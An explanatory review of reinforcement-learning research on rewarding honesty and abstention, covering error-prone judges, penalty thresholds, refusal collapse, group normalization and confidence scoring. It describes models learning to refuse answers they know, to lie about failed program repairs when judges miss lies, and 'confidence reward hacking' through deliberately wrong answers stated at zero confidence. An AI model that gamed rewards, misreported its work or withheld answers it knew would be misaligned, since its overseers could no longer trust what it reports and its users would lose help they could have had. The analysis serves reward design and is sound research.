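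Another experiment fits a threshold near 50%. When Yue and Vance rejected 80% of the right answers to a given type of question, refusals on new questions of that type rose by 39 percentage points, compared with only 10 when they rejected 50%.

In other cases, the trained model refused more often than the formula predicts. When the grader rejected four of the 12 training answers, it still rewarded naming a former-state capital two thirds of the time, yet Llama refused 85% of these questions. Some of the extra refusals probably came from the grader's strictness on other questions, since Llama refused 31% even when the grader accepted all 12 answers.

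Llama also refused 62–95% of the questions about capitals of former states where its own judge would have accepted the answer. On a new question, the model has no verdict on its answer, only its own confidence and what it has learned about that kind of question. A judge that rejects some answers on a topic can therefore train the model to refuse nearly all questions about it.

The formula is least useful when α is close to the critical rate. At the looser cut, the Qwen judge would have rejected 30% of Llama's right answers about former states, which is below 50%, but the trained models refused 42% on average, with individual runs ranging from 10% to 68%. This cut looked good by the usual measures, because Llama earned nearly as much true reward as at the default cut and gave only a third as many wrong answers.

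Yue and Vance also tested an expected-reward rule against their results. It failed to explain the differences between judges at the strictest cut, with an R² of −0.68, which is worse than predicting the same average for every judge. So a critical α can help identify which kinds of claim are at risk, but it poorly predicts how many of them a particular model will withhold.

As an alternative to tightening the judge, Yue and Vance left the cut at 0.5 and raised the reward for "I don't know" to 0.85. With the Qwen judge, the trained Qwen model then refused only 5% of the former-state capitals, compared with 82% under the strictest cut. But the judge still rewarded many wrong answers. The model answered 33% of new questions wrongly, compared with 16% when it trained with the answer key and the same 0.85 reward.

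The trained models had 7–8 billion parameters and gave answers a few words long, so these experiments don't show how larger models would behave or what would happen with longer answers. The effect also appeared in three smaller models, but more weakly. Yue and Vance looked for a similar pattern in open-ended requests, but the judges' rejections of harmless answers didn't concentrate on particular categories, so they didn't train a model on that task.

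The only hedge available was "I don't know". If the model could also have earned a reward for "a city in Italy", it might have learned to give vague answers about the Roman Empire instead of declining to answer. Rejected answers earned 0, whereas an honesty penalty would make their reward negative. With a penalty of 4 and the same 0.5 for a hedge, the critical α would fall from 50% to 10%, so a much smaller chance of rejection could be enough to make a model withhold answers in a category.

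### The model's own vote as the judge

Better-informed judges avoided the problem at their default settings. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, or with the Qwen judge able to see the reference answer, the trained models refused none of the questions about capitals of former states whose answers they had known. When Yue and Vance made the Qwen judge that saw the reference answer stricter, so that it accepted only 35% of answers, refusals of these questions returned.

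Models learned little about individual answers even from these judges. Yue and Vance compared each trained model with the untrained one, which answered every question 32 times and abstained where its answers agreed least. The trained models chose which questions to answer about as well as the untrained model did with this rule. The best-informed judges' knowledge led to about one corrected answer per hundred new questions.

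This suggested that a model could do without an outside judge. Before training, Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers to each training question. If at least 20 agreed, the shared answer became the key, so the method didn't need known correct answers. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward.

Averaged over both models and all three sets of questions, this grader did only 0.2 points worse than the answer key on a 100-point scale. Qwen refused 9% of the questions about former-state capitals that it could previously answer, and Llama refused 11%. Under the strictest Qwen judge, they refused 82% and 98%.

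The vote works because it ties acceptance to the model's own confidence. If the model consistently gives the same true answer, that answer passes even if another model would find it surprising, so α is close to zero for the claims the model is most confident in. But a mistake the model makes consistently also passes.

That weakness showed when Qwen trained on TriviaQA, the remaining set of questions. When 20–25 of the 32 samples agreed on an answer, it was right only 47% of the time, so the vote rewarded many answers that were more likely wrong than right. The trained model scored 3.4 points lower than one trained with the answer key. Requiring 27 matching samples removed the gap, but finding the right number takes questions with known answers. Too strict a rule also brings back the refusals. On PopQA, when all 32 samples had to agree, Qwen refused 24% of the questions about capitals of former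 states, and Llama refused 59%.

Longer training may be riskier. Gupta and Joshi describe models that trained on their own majority answers over large sets of questions and eventually collapsed. In one run, the reward's accuracy fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within 260 steps, while the reward kept rising. Yue and Vance fixed the votes before training began and trained for only 120 steps, and none of their 18 runs with the 20-vote rule collapsed.

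## From expected reward to trained behaviour

A policy that maximized expected reward would switch from plain claims to hedges at the threshold. But training changes a policy through small updates, which can leave its switching point short of the threshold or past it. The policy learns only from answers it samples, so a kind of answer that becomes rare gets little feedback. An update made for one question also changes the answers to others. The policy's accuracy changes during training too, which shifts the expected reward of answering relative to hedging. The experiments below used an answer key or a program to grade answers, so judge errors did not affect their results.

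### Training at penalties from 0 to 20

*Honesty over Accuracy* calls its training method Reinforced Hesitation. A correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −λ. The team trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on 80,000 puzzles about an island where each inhabitant either always tells the truth or always lies. About two thirds of the puzzles were easy and the rest were hard.

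| Penalty, λ | Credence needed to answer | Behavior late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Almost never abstains; about 15% of answers wrong |
| 1, 2 or 5 | 0.50–0.83 | Abstains on 5–10% of easy puzzles and 60–95% of hard ones; under 2% wrong |
| 10 | 0.91 | Abstains on about 10% of easy puzzles and over 95% of hard ones; under 1% wrong |
| 20 | 0.95 | Always abstains |

In the run with a penalty of 10, the model was abstaining on 97% of the easy puzzles around step 80, but on only 10% by step 300. Anyone who had stopped the run at step 80 would have concluded that this penalty makes the model useless.

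The model that collapsed at a penalty of 20 did not maximise expected reward. The model trained at a penalty of 10 averaged 0.559 points per puzzle when scored with a penalty of 20, while answering "I don't know" every time scores 0. The same model could therefore have learned a much better policy at a penalty of 20, but training did not find it. The formatting rule may have contributed. A reply that broke the required format or ran past 4,096 tokens lost half of λ, which is 10 points at a penalty of 20, and before training about 90% of replies to hard puzzles and 25% of replies to easy ones exceeded the token limit. Early attempts therefore lost many points even without giving a wrong answer, and a short "I don't know" avoided that loss.

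On competition mathematics, with the larger Qwen3.5-4B, no penalty up to 10 caused a collapse.

| Penalty, λ | Correct | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% |
| 2 | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% |
| 5 | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% |

Comparing neighboring rows gives a rough check on the threshold. Per 100 problems, the model trained with a penalty of 10 gave 19.0 fewer correct answers and 2.5 fewer wrong ones than the model trained with a penalty of 5, so about 88% of the additional answers it withheld were correct. That is slightly below the 91% threshold for a penalty of 10, so withholding them raised the reward. Between penalties of 2 and 5, 83% of the additional withheld answers were correct, which matches the threshold almost exactly. Between 1 and 2, 90% were correct, far above the 67% threshold, so withholding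 them lowered the reward. These are net differences between separately trained models, but they suggest that training can end up close to the calculated threshold when the model starts out fairly accurate.

The team also trained a single model with a penalty drawn at random for each problem and stated in the prompt. Its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest stated penalty, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models. A model trained at the average penalty of 3.6 did slightly better. With the penalty stated in the question, as Kalai and colleagues propose for tests, the model in this experiment mostly learned a single compromise threshold.

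### A sure reward against an uncertain one

Bottman and Oblomkov reduce the choice to a sure reward b against an attempt that earns r with probability p and nothing otherwise. Suppose that k of the n answers in a group take the sure reward and the rest are attempts. Subtracting the group's average from each answer's expected reward gives

$$A_{\text{sure}} = \frac{n-k}{n}\,(b - pr), \qquad A_{\text{attempt}} = \frac{k}{n}\,(pr - b).$$

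Whatever the mix of the two options in the group, they break even at b = pr. If every answer takes the sure reward, each reward equals the group average, b, so the group produces no update. The reward therefore can't bring back attempts once they have disappeared from the samples.

To apply this to abstention, add λ to every reward, which changes nothing because the group's average rises by the same amount. "I don't know" then earns b = λ, a correct answer earns r = 1 + λ and a wrong answer earns 0. Attempts win when p is above λ/(1+λ), which is Chow's rule again. Solved for the penalty, the break-even point is

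$$\lambda^* = \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Here p is the model's average success rate before reinforcement learning, which a designer can measure in advance. Chow's rule instead uses the probability of being right on one particular question.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested the prediction with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The untrained model was right on 70.1% of the problems it answered, so λ* = 0.701/0.299, or about 2.34. They trained it for 100 steps at four penalties.

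| Penalty | Multiple of λ* | Accuracy needed to answer | Abstention on new problems after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.9 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 3% |
| 2.9 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 6% |
| 9.4 | 4 | 0.90 | At least 99% (two runs) |

At 1.25 times λ*, the model should have learned to abstain if its accuracy had stayed at 70%. But its accuracy on the training problems it answered passed the required 75% within 40 steps, and it kept answering. Most of this gain probably came from solving problems better rather than from declining hard ones, because accuracy rose by a similar amount at the lowest penalty, where the model answered nearly everything. At four times λ*, accuracy reached 80% in one run and 77% in the other, well short of the required 90%, and the model stopped answering between steps 40 and 80.

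The model did not apply the threshold to each problem separately. At the highest penalty, it declined even problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training, where answering would probably have earned more. At penalties below λ*, it answered most of the problems on which its success rate was too low to justify answering. For nearly every problem, its average accuracy seems to have determined whether it answered. Only the run at 1.25 times λ* was somewhat selective, declining 11% of the problems that the untrained model had solved at most five times in eight and 1% of the others.

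### Getting better before the attempts run out

When the success rate p is below the break-even value b/r, every update makes attempts rarer, but the remaining attempts also teach the model to succeed more often. Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race between the two effects. If p passes b/r while attempts are still common, the updates change direction and attempts recover, but if attempts run out first, the collapse is permanent.

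One study used a logic task in which a 3-billion-parameter model had to say whether a statement followed from a set of rules. Answering "it follows" earned a sure reward, even without a proof, while "it doesn't follow" earned a reward only if the model also gave a valid supporting list. The study measured behaviour on statements that didn't follow, so the answer with the sure reward was a bluff rather than a hedge, but the payoffs compare in the same way. The two answers break even when the expected value of the uncertain reward, pr, equals the sure reward, b, so that pr/b is 1.

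A control experiment replaced the checker with a lottery that paid attempts at random, with a probability equal to the model's initial success rate. The expected rewards were equal at the start, but only the checker rewarded improvement. At a payoff ratio of 0.95, the share of statements given the correct verdict first fell and then recovered in all four checker runs, reaching 68–85% after 160 steps. All four lottery runs ended at 1% or less. Training with the checker had raised the success rate from 0.77 to about 0.87, enough to put the payoff ratio above 1.

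The checker helps runs recover only close to break-even. At 0.80, runs with the checker collapsed as the lottery runs did. At 0.93, one of two seeds recovered within 100 steps, while the other was still low.

*Honesty over Accuracy* reports that the model temporarily abstained on easy puzzles, and interprets this as the model learning where to abstain. Bottman and Oblomkov suggest that a race could also explain it. The two explanations are compatible. The model resumed answering easy puzzles, perhaps because its few remaining attempts succeeded often enough, but it did not resume answering hard ones. A lottery control on the same puzzles would show how much of the recovery came from improvement.

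### Paying generously first

A model that has already improved can be trained with a harsher reward than an untrained one. Bottman and Oblomkov therefore propose training at a payoff ratio above 1 until the success rate has risen, then cutting the ratio once the trained model's own success rate keeps it above 1. For a penalty λ, this means starting low and raising λ only while it stays below p/(1 − p), where p is the current accuracy. The penalty should start below 2.3 for a model with 70% accuracy, and can rise to as much as 4 at 80% and 9 at 90%.

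On a harder version of the logic task, the model was first trained with a reward given only for valid proofs and lists. Training then switched to a harsher reward, whose payoff ratio was 0.92 for the untrained model and 1.07 for the improved one. In three runs, the improved model gave the correct verdict on at least 67% of the statements throughout and ended at 78–82%. The untrained model, which started directly on the harsher reward, fell to 4–15% and ended at 20–47%.

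Improvement during the generous phase matters as well as the generosity itself. One run on the easier task used a lottery for that phase, and the success rate stayed at 0.76. After the cut, correct verdicts fell to 29% before recovering under the checker. With the checker in both phases, correct verdicts never fell below 89%.

Rewards that are too generous can teach a model to make false claims. In a separate experiment on finding bugs, two models trained at a payoff ratio of 3 called about half of correct programs buggy. The equivalent risk in question answering is that a long phase of generous rewards teaches the model to answer questions that have no answer. Bottman and Oblomkov did not try the schedule on abstention, so the penalties above come from their formula rather than from a test.

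### How hard questions can silence easy ones

Gradient steps would find the right policy if the model had a separate setting for each question. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a simple model of training, except for questions very close to the threshold. But a language model uses the same weights for every question, and its readiness to answer any one of them depends partly on a general tendency to answer.

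Suppose the penalty is 4 and the model gets 95% of familiar questions right and 30% of obscure ones. Answering a familiar question earns 5 × 0.95 − 4 = 0.75 on average, and answering an obscure one earns 5 × 0.3 − 4 = −2.5. The best policy answers the familiar questions and declines the obscure ones. But if 60% of the training questions are obscure, answering everything earns

$$0.4 \times 0.75 - 0.6 \times 2.5 = -1.2$$

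per question. The early updates therefore lower the general tendency to answer, and the familiar questions go silent along with the obscure ones.

The model could still learn to tell the two kinds apart, but by then it hardly answers anything and so learns very slowly. Let a be the probability of answering, which the model controls through an internal score v, with a = 1/(1 + e^(−v)). If answering earns m on average, the expected reward is am, and its slope with respect to v is

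$$a(1-a)\,m.$$

The factor a(1 − a) falls from 0.25 at a = 0.5 to about 0.001 at a = 0.001, so the push back toward answering a familiar question is about 250 times weaker.

Developers usually add a term that should prevent such drift. It subtracts from the reward a charge for moving away from the starting model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and multiplied by a small weight β. Che and colleagues show that this anchor weakens at the same rate as the reward. If the score started at v₀, the combined slope is

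$$a(1-a)\left[m - \beta\,(v - v_0)\right].$$

The anchor's pull inside the brackets grows as v falls, but β is typically between 0.001 and 0.05. With β = 0.01 and an average loss of 1.2, a general tendency to answer would have to fall by 120 before the two terms balanced, and by then the model would in practice never answer. The total penalty is also too small to make abstention unattractive. For a model that starts out answering 88% of questions, complete silence has a divergence of about 2.1, which at this β gives a penalty of 0.02 points, while silence avoids a loss of about one point per question. The anchor would keep the model answering if it measured the divergence in the opposite direction, because that penalty grows without limit as answers disappear, but standard training does not do this.

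As the model stops answering, its average reward rises from a negative number toward zero, so this failure looks like progress on the reward curve.

In the models that Che and colleagues analyze, the collapse occurs only when answering everything loses reward on average, questions share a limited set of signals for deciding whether to answer, and abstention is an action the model chooses during training.

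### The collapse in real models

To test the mechanism, Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of factual questions, some that it usually got right and some that it usually got wrong. The first token of each reply had to be a marker for either answering or refusing, so they could directly read the probability that the model would answer. On 500 new easier questions, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten steps in all three runs. When they forced the model to answer these questions, it was still right 94–97% of the time.

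A control experiment removed the reward updates from the harder questions and kept everything else the same, and the median stayed at 1.000. The penalties on the harder questions had therefore suppressed answers to the easier ones. At the end of the collapsed runs, the updates from both the reward and the anchor were essentially zero, as the analysis predicts.

A single run with the 7-billion-parameter version also collapsed within ten steps. It stayed near a probability of 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps, then recovered to a median of 1.0 and a mean of 0.65. So a collapsed run can recover, but few developers would wait that long.

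These tests are a hard case because Che and colleagues built the mixture so that answering everything lost reward, and their models had to choose whether to answer in the first token, before any reasoning. The models in *Honesty over Accuracy* reasoned before deciding, so they had more evidence about the particular problem. That may be why the puzzle model stayed selective at a penalty of 10, which requires 91% accuracy, even though the model trained without a penalty got only 84% of the puzzles right.

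But reasoning first does not guarantee a good result. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a reward of 1 for success, c for a safe fallback and 0 for an error, which is equivalent to an error penalty of c/(1 − c). With ordinary training, Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned to abstain on every mathematics problem at c = 0.4, a penalty of only 0.67. A small network in a maze collapsed to always choosing the fallback at every tested value of c from 0.3 upward, as did a 4-billion-parameter model playing Minesweeper at 0.5. The maze network learned a useful policy when the fallback reward was below its current success rate, which is the comparison of b with pr for r = 1. A mild penalty can therefore make a weak model abstain on everything, even though a strong model still answers selectively under a much harsher one.

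Arora and colleagues also trace the collapse to updates that vanish once a model almost always gives the same kind of answer. Their remedy is to maximize a different quantity,

$$(1-c)\,\log P(\text{success}) + c\,\log\left(1 - P(\text{error})\right).$$

The logarithm of the success probability falls without limit as that probability approaches zero, so a rare success gets a large update. On AIME, a set of competition problems, the most cautious setting of a 4-billion-parameter model (c = 0.8, a penalty of 4) made errors on 8.9% of problems, compared with 79.1% for the setting with no caution. Its share of problems solved was only 3.1 percentage points lower. Both settings used the same model, with the desired level of caution given in the prompt, so the weak response to stated penalties in *Honesty over Accuracy* was not inevitable.

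### When group normalization erases the penalty

The original version of GRPO calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Che and colleagues show that this division can cancel the designer's penalty.

Suppose a group of eight samples contains seven "I don't know" responses and one answer, with a penalty of 4 for a wrong answer. If the answer is right, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the answer's advantage is 0.875/0.33, or 2.65. If it is wrong, the average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 1.32, so its advantage is −3.5/1.32, or −2.65. The penalty is four times the reward for a right answer, but dividing by the standard deviation makes the two updates equally strong. In a group of G samples with one answer, both have size √(G − 1),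 whatever the penalty. Any penalty therefore acts like a penalty of 1, and the accuracy above which the updates favor answering moves to one half.

In their analysis, this happens only when answers are so rare that a group seldom contains more than one. While answers are common, the division leaves the intended threshold in place. At a penalty of 4, the updates for a question that the model gets right 70% of the time therefore lower the answer rate while answers are common and raise it once they are rare. The rate settles at a low level that depends on the group size. Che and colleagues checked the first part of this analysis on real questions by training only a small component that decides whether to answer or abstain. Once answers were rare, penalties of 1, 4 and 9 produced the same updates.

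Normalization can't explain the collapses in *Honesty over Accuracy*, in the school mathematics runs or in Che and colleagues' tests with full language models, because all of those experiments subtracted the average without dividing. It does help explain why TruthRL, which uses a penalty of 1, reported good results, since the division erases nothing at that penalty.

The shift depends on the task. Bottman and Oblomkov calculate that dividing would lower the break-even payoff ratio on their logic task from about 1 to 0.77, because groups in which every attempt succeeds would get very large updates. They did not train a model that way.

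### Adding a judge that makes mistakes

None of these experiments combined a penalty with a faulty judge, so the consequences described here are inferred. With such a judge, the success rate p becomes the rate at which the judge accepts the model's claims, which is 1 − α when the model is certain and right.

Two models that face a penalty of 4 can start at the same payoff ratio, 0.7 × 5/4 = 0.875, for different reasons. One is right 70% of the time and has a perfect judge. The other is always right, but its judge flags 30% of true claims, as in the opening case. The first model can still improve, and if its accuracy passes 80% before it stops attempting answers, it will keep answering. The second can't raise its ratio by learning, because it is already always right. Its judge works like the lottery, rewarding true claims at a fixed rate however good they are, and every lottery run that started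 below break-even collapsed, even at a ratio of 0.95. Hedging caused by the judge's mistakes is therefore less likely to correct itself than hedging caused by the model's own mistakes.

When the judge rejects a true claim, more practice at finding the truth won't raise the acceptance rate. The model can still raise it by adding evidence that leads the judge to accept the claim, or by replacing the claim with a false one that the judge accepts.

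For the same reason, starting with a low penalty would only postpone the problem. The model would keep making surprising true claims for a while, but the judge would go on rejecting them at the same rate, and the model would start making fewer of them when the penalty rose. A schedule based on the average acceptance rate could miss this, since gains on ordinary claims would hide the lack of progress on surprising ones.

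A judge's errors on some claims could also make a model less willing to state others, just as hard questions led models to stop answering easy ones. Suppose a model is always right, and its judge accepts 99% of its ordinary claims and 60% of its surprising ones. If half the training questions are surprising, the average acceptance rate is 79.5%, just below the 80% needed to break even with a penalty of 4. Answering everything then loses reward on average, even though the model never makes a mistake. Training could then reduce the model's general tendency to answer, even when the claim is ordinary. Yue and Vance's models showed a milder form of this when they refused to name many capitals that their own judge would have accepted.

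If the judge always gives the same claim the same verdict, a group in which every sample either states that claim or says "I don't know" contains only two different rewards. As Bottman and Oblomkov note, group normalization then makes the advantages depend only on how many samples got each reward, so the size of the penalty has no effect even when claims are common. In the opening case, training would push the model toward stating its claim on seven questions in ten and equally hard against it on the other three. The model would keep making the claims, although they lose half a point each on average. If the verdicts instead varied at random between samples, claims in groups of twenty would fall to just under a quarter of the answers and stay there.

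Dividing by the spread does not solve the problem, though. At a penalty of 4, a model that gives one fixed answer to each question and is right only 60% of the time should stay silent. By the same arithmetic, the updates would train it to bluff, even with a perfect judge.

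## Keeping plain true claims worth making

If a model hedges claims it can reliably get right, its designer can change the size of the penalty, adjust the reward to account for the judge's error rates, score the model's numerical confidence, or make the judge more accurate. The first three change only how the designer uses the judge's verdicts, so the judge's errors limit how much they can help.

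### A penalty big enough for lies and small enough for truths

The penalty is there to deter false claims, so the designer can't just cut it until the hedging stops. Suppose that a lie earns g more than the best honest answer if the judge misses it. A model that failed to repair a program, for example, might earn 1 by reporting success and 0 by admitting failure, so g = 1. The judge flags a share 1 − m of lies, and each flag takes away C. Lying therefore loses reward on average when

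$$C > \frac{g}{1-m}.$$

A model that is certain of a true claim must also earn more by stating it plainly than by hedging. By the formula derived earlier, that requires

$$C < \frac{1-h}{\alpha}.$$

Some value of C meets both conditions only if

$$\frac{1-m}{\alpha} > \frac{g}{1-h}.$$

The left side is how many times more often the judge flags a lie than a true claim. The right side is what a lie gains divided by what a hedge gives up. If adding "probably" costs very little, the judge has to separate lies from truths very well. (These limits follow from the same simple error model as the earlier formulas and are not published results.)

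Take g = 1, a judge that misses 20% of lies, and a hedge that earns 0.8.

| False-positive rate, α | Lowest C that deters lies | Highest C that keeps certain truths plain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.25 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 1.25 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 1.25 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 1 |

Any C between 1.25 and 4 works at α = 0.05, but no value works at α = 0.2. With a flag penalty of 1.1, for example, lying would still increase reward, and the model would already add "probably" to truths it is certain of.

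Within a workable range, lower values of C are usually better, because most claims are a little uncertain. At α = 0.05 and C = 1.25, a plain claim gets more reward than the hedge once the model's credence is above 0.85. That threshold rises to 0.93 at C = 2, and at C = 4 the model has to be certain.

A stricter judge lowers both limits. It catches more lies, so a smaller penalty deters them, but it also flags more true claims, so that penalty can discourage those too. The rates below are invented, and g and h are the same as before.

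| Judge | α | m | Lowest C | Highest C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.02 | 0.5 | 2 | 10 |
| Moderate | 0.05 | 0.2 | 1.25 | 4 |
| Strict | 0.15 | 0.05 | 1.05 | 1.33 |
| Very strict | 0.3 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.67 |

When a judge ranks claims by how doubtful they look and flags everything past a cutoff, tightening the cutoff usually narrows the range until it disappears. The first claims the judge flags are mostly false, but each further tightening brings in a larger share of true ones. A lenient judge with a large penalty can therefore leave more room for plain true claims than a strict judge with a small one.

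A lenient judge misses some kinds of lies more often than others. If a model finds a kind that the judge passes 95% of the time, deterring it takes a flag penalty of at least 1/0.05 = 20, well above the upper limit of 10. The lower limit can also rise as the model improves. For the judge whose detection rate fell from 68% to 17% as the answers came from stronger models, the flag penalty needed would rise from about 1.5 to 5.9.

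Lowering the reward for hedging, h, raises the upper limit. At α = 0.2, cutting h from 0.8 to 0.5 raises the limit from 1 to 2.5, which reopens a range from 1.25 to 2.5. Any h below 0.75 leaves some range open. But the cut also reduces the reward for honest hedges.

Lowering h also doesn't affect whether a range exists when the hedge is the honest alternative to the lie. Suppose a model doesn't know a date and can either invent one or say it doesn't know and earn h. The lie then gains g = 1 − h, and the condition reduces to 1 − m > α for every h. Cutting h raises both limits in the same proportion because it also increases the gain from inventing a date.

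It may be better to change the two kinds of reward separately. In the program example, raising the reward for admitting failure from 0 to 0.5 halves g and lowers the minimum flag penalty from 1.25 to about 0.63. A penalty between 0.63 and 1 would then work even at α = 0.2 and h = 0.8. But the model may then have less reason to try hard at the repair.

Bottman and Oblomkov propose starting with a generous reward and cutting it later. This gives the model time to improve but doesn't change the upper limit, which depends on the judge.

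### Correcting the reward for known error rates

A designer who knows how often the judge errs can adjust the rewards so that the errors cancel on average. Cai and colleagues do this by replacing the verdict R, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a flag, with

$$\hat R = \frac{R-m}{1-m-\alpha}.$$

This corrected value averages exactly 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. An honesty reward should instead average 1 for a true claim and −λ for a false one, so the designer would multiply the corrected value by C and subtract λ.

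With α = 0.3, m = 0.1 and a penalty of 4, a pass then earns 3.5 and a flag earns −4.83. On average, a true claim earns 0.7 × 3.5 − 0.3 × 4.83 = 1 and a false one earns −4. If "I don't know" earns 0, making the claim has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the model's credence is above 0.8, the same threshold as with a perfect judge.

Dividing both rewards by 3.5 gives 1 for a pass and −1.38 for a flag, so the designer could have got the same threshold by setting the penalty to 1.38 in the first place. That is below 2.3, the critical penalty for α = 0.3 when a hedge earns nothing. The correction uses the error rates to find a suitable penalty. It changes how judged claims compare with a hedge, but not which of two judged claims earns more.

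The correction also makes training noisier. In this example a pass and a flag differ by 8.33 points instead of 5, and the gap grows without limit as 1 − m − α approaches zero. Cai and colleagues therefore offer a second version, the forward correction, which multiplies the update for a passed answer by α and the update for a flagged one by α − 1. The updates for right answers cancel on average, while wrong answers become less likely. This version needs only α as long as the model can't abstain. If it can, "I don't know" needs a multiplier too, and that multiplier must be −(1 − m − α)/C to keep the intended threshold, which requires knowing m again.

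In their main test on a real checker, Cai and colleagues trained four small models on mathematics. A program compared each answer with an answer key, and a small language model rechecked about a tenth of the rejected answers. They used the rechecks to estimate α and applied the forward correction. The table gives average accuracy on six problem sets.

| Model | Program alone | With rechecks | With rechecks and correction |
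|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 31.6% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 50.8% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 15.9% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 41.1% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

The correction gained 1.4 to 2.4 points over the program alone. It has to skip GRPO's usual division by the spread of rewards, because the corrected rewards are a stretched and shifted copy of the original ones, and dividing would produce the same updates as the original rewards.

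All of this assumes the error rates are the same everywhere. Cai and colleagues tested a milder case in which they vary, using a simulated checker that rejected 5% of right answers in some formats and 45% in others. Without a correction, accuracy fell to 17.6%, below the untrained model's 20.3%. With the two corrections, it reached 31.2% and 31.9%. So the method can still work when error rates are uneven. In this test, though, right answers passed more often than wrong ones in every format (at least 55% against 20%), and the model couldn't earn a fixed reward by hedging instead.

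The correction did much worse when the answer key contained wrong answers. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a mathematics model on data in which half the reference answers were wrong answers from another run of the model. The forward correction did no better than ordinary GRPO, even when given the true error rate. All five methods they tried ended 3.1 to 7.3 points below training on clean data. On a set of 600 database questions, where people had made the mistakes in the answer key, models trained with the correction were 5.1 to 16.3 points less accurate than models trained on a repaired key.

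A wrong answer key and a judge that tends to reject surprising truths both produce errors on particular questions, where the grader may reject the right answer every time. No adjustment based on an average error rate can make that answer earn more than the one the grader accepts.

The judge described earlier flags 40% of surprising truths and 1% of ordinary ones, or 4.9% overall. Suppose it also catches every lie, and the penalty for a flagged claim is 4. Correcting for the overall flag rate, so that true claims earn 1 on average, raises the reward for a pass from 1 to 1.26. Surprising truths then earn an average of −0.85 instead of −1, which is still worse than silence, while ordinary truths earn 1.21, more than the intended 1.

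Correcting each kind of claim separately would fix the average. A pass on a surprising claim would earn 4.33, and surprising truths would earn 1 on average. But somebody has to sort the claims into kinds and measure both error rates for each. If the judge actually passed half of the surprising lies, an invented surprising claim would earn 0.5 × 4.33 − 0.5 × 4 = 0.17 on average, more than saying "I don't know".

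### Scoring a stated confidence

A model can state a plain claim and attach a number for how sure it is, instead of choosing between the claim and a hedge. The designer then rewards the number's accuracy using a proper scoring rule, under which reporting the true probability earns the highest expected reward.

A common one is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated confidence s and the outcome y, which is 1 if the claim is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the claim has probability p of being right, the average loss is

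$$p(1-s)^2 + (1-p)s^2 = (s-p)^2 + p(1-p),$$

which is smallest at s = p. A model that is right 80% of the time loses 0.16 on average by saying 80%, 0.20 by saying 100% and 0.25 by saying 50%. Both bluffing and needless doubt cost reward.

When the Brier score is the only reward, a model can avoid any penalty by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating 0% confidence, while an answer with an honest 50% confidence loses 0.25 on average. "I don't know" also avoids the penalty if the grader counts it as wrong and the model reports 0% confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, and found that it can happen in training on ordinary question sets.

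The fix is to pay for being right as well. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use

$$y - (s-y)^2.$$

A model that reports its confidence accurately earns an average reward of p², where p is the probability that its answer is right. It therefore earns the most by giving the answer most likely to be right, and even a 10% guess earns more than a deliberate mistake. Tan and colleagues show that this protection fails if the Brier term has more weight than correctness. With twice the weight, an answer with a 25% chance of being right would lose 0.125 on average, so a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence would score higher.

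Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages. They removed some of the relevant passages so that the model would often have good reason for doubt. They measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy among answers with similar confidence. Ordinary training produced a calibration error of 0.37 with 63.0% accuracy, and training with their reward produced an error of 0.03 with 62.1% accuracy. On mathematics, the error fell from 0.26 to 0.10.

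Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, avoid the flaw in another way. Their model first gives an answer, which training leaves alone, and then rates its confidence from 0 to 10. The rating is rescaled to between 0 and 1. The reward is the logarithm of that confidence if the answer is right, and the logarithm of one minus the confidence if it is wrong. Confident mistakes are therefore heavily penalized, though the penalty is capped because the logarithm of zero is infinite. The untrained model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, had a calibration error of 0.35 on the trivia questions used for training. Training improved its calibration substantially, including on question sets it had not seen. Because the answer is fixed, the model can't raise its reward by making the answer vaguer or wrong.

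A third line of work starts from the confidence targets that Kalai and colleagues proposed. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Wu, Liu and colleagues first put a random target in each question and penalized mistakes to match. The model mostly ignored the target and refused too often, even when the target was zero. So they asked for a confidence instead and averaged the reward over every possible target, with the model counted as abstaining whenever its confidence fell short. If all targets are equally likely, the average is

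$$2sy - s^2,$$

which is the same as Damani and colleagues' reward written out. Paying for accuracy and an honest number thus amounts to training for every penalty at once.

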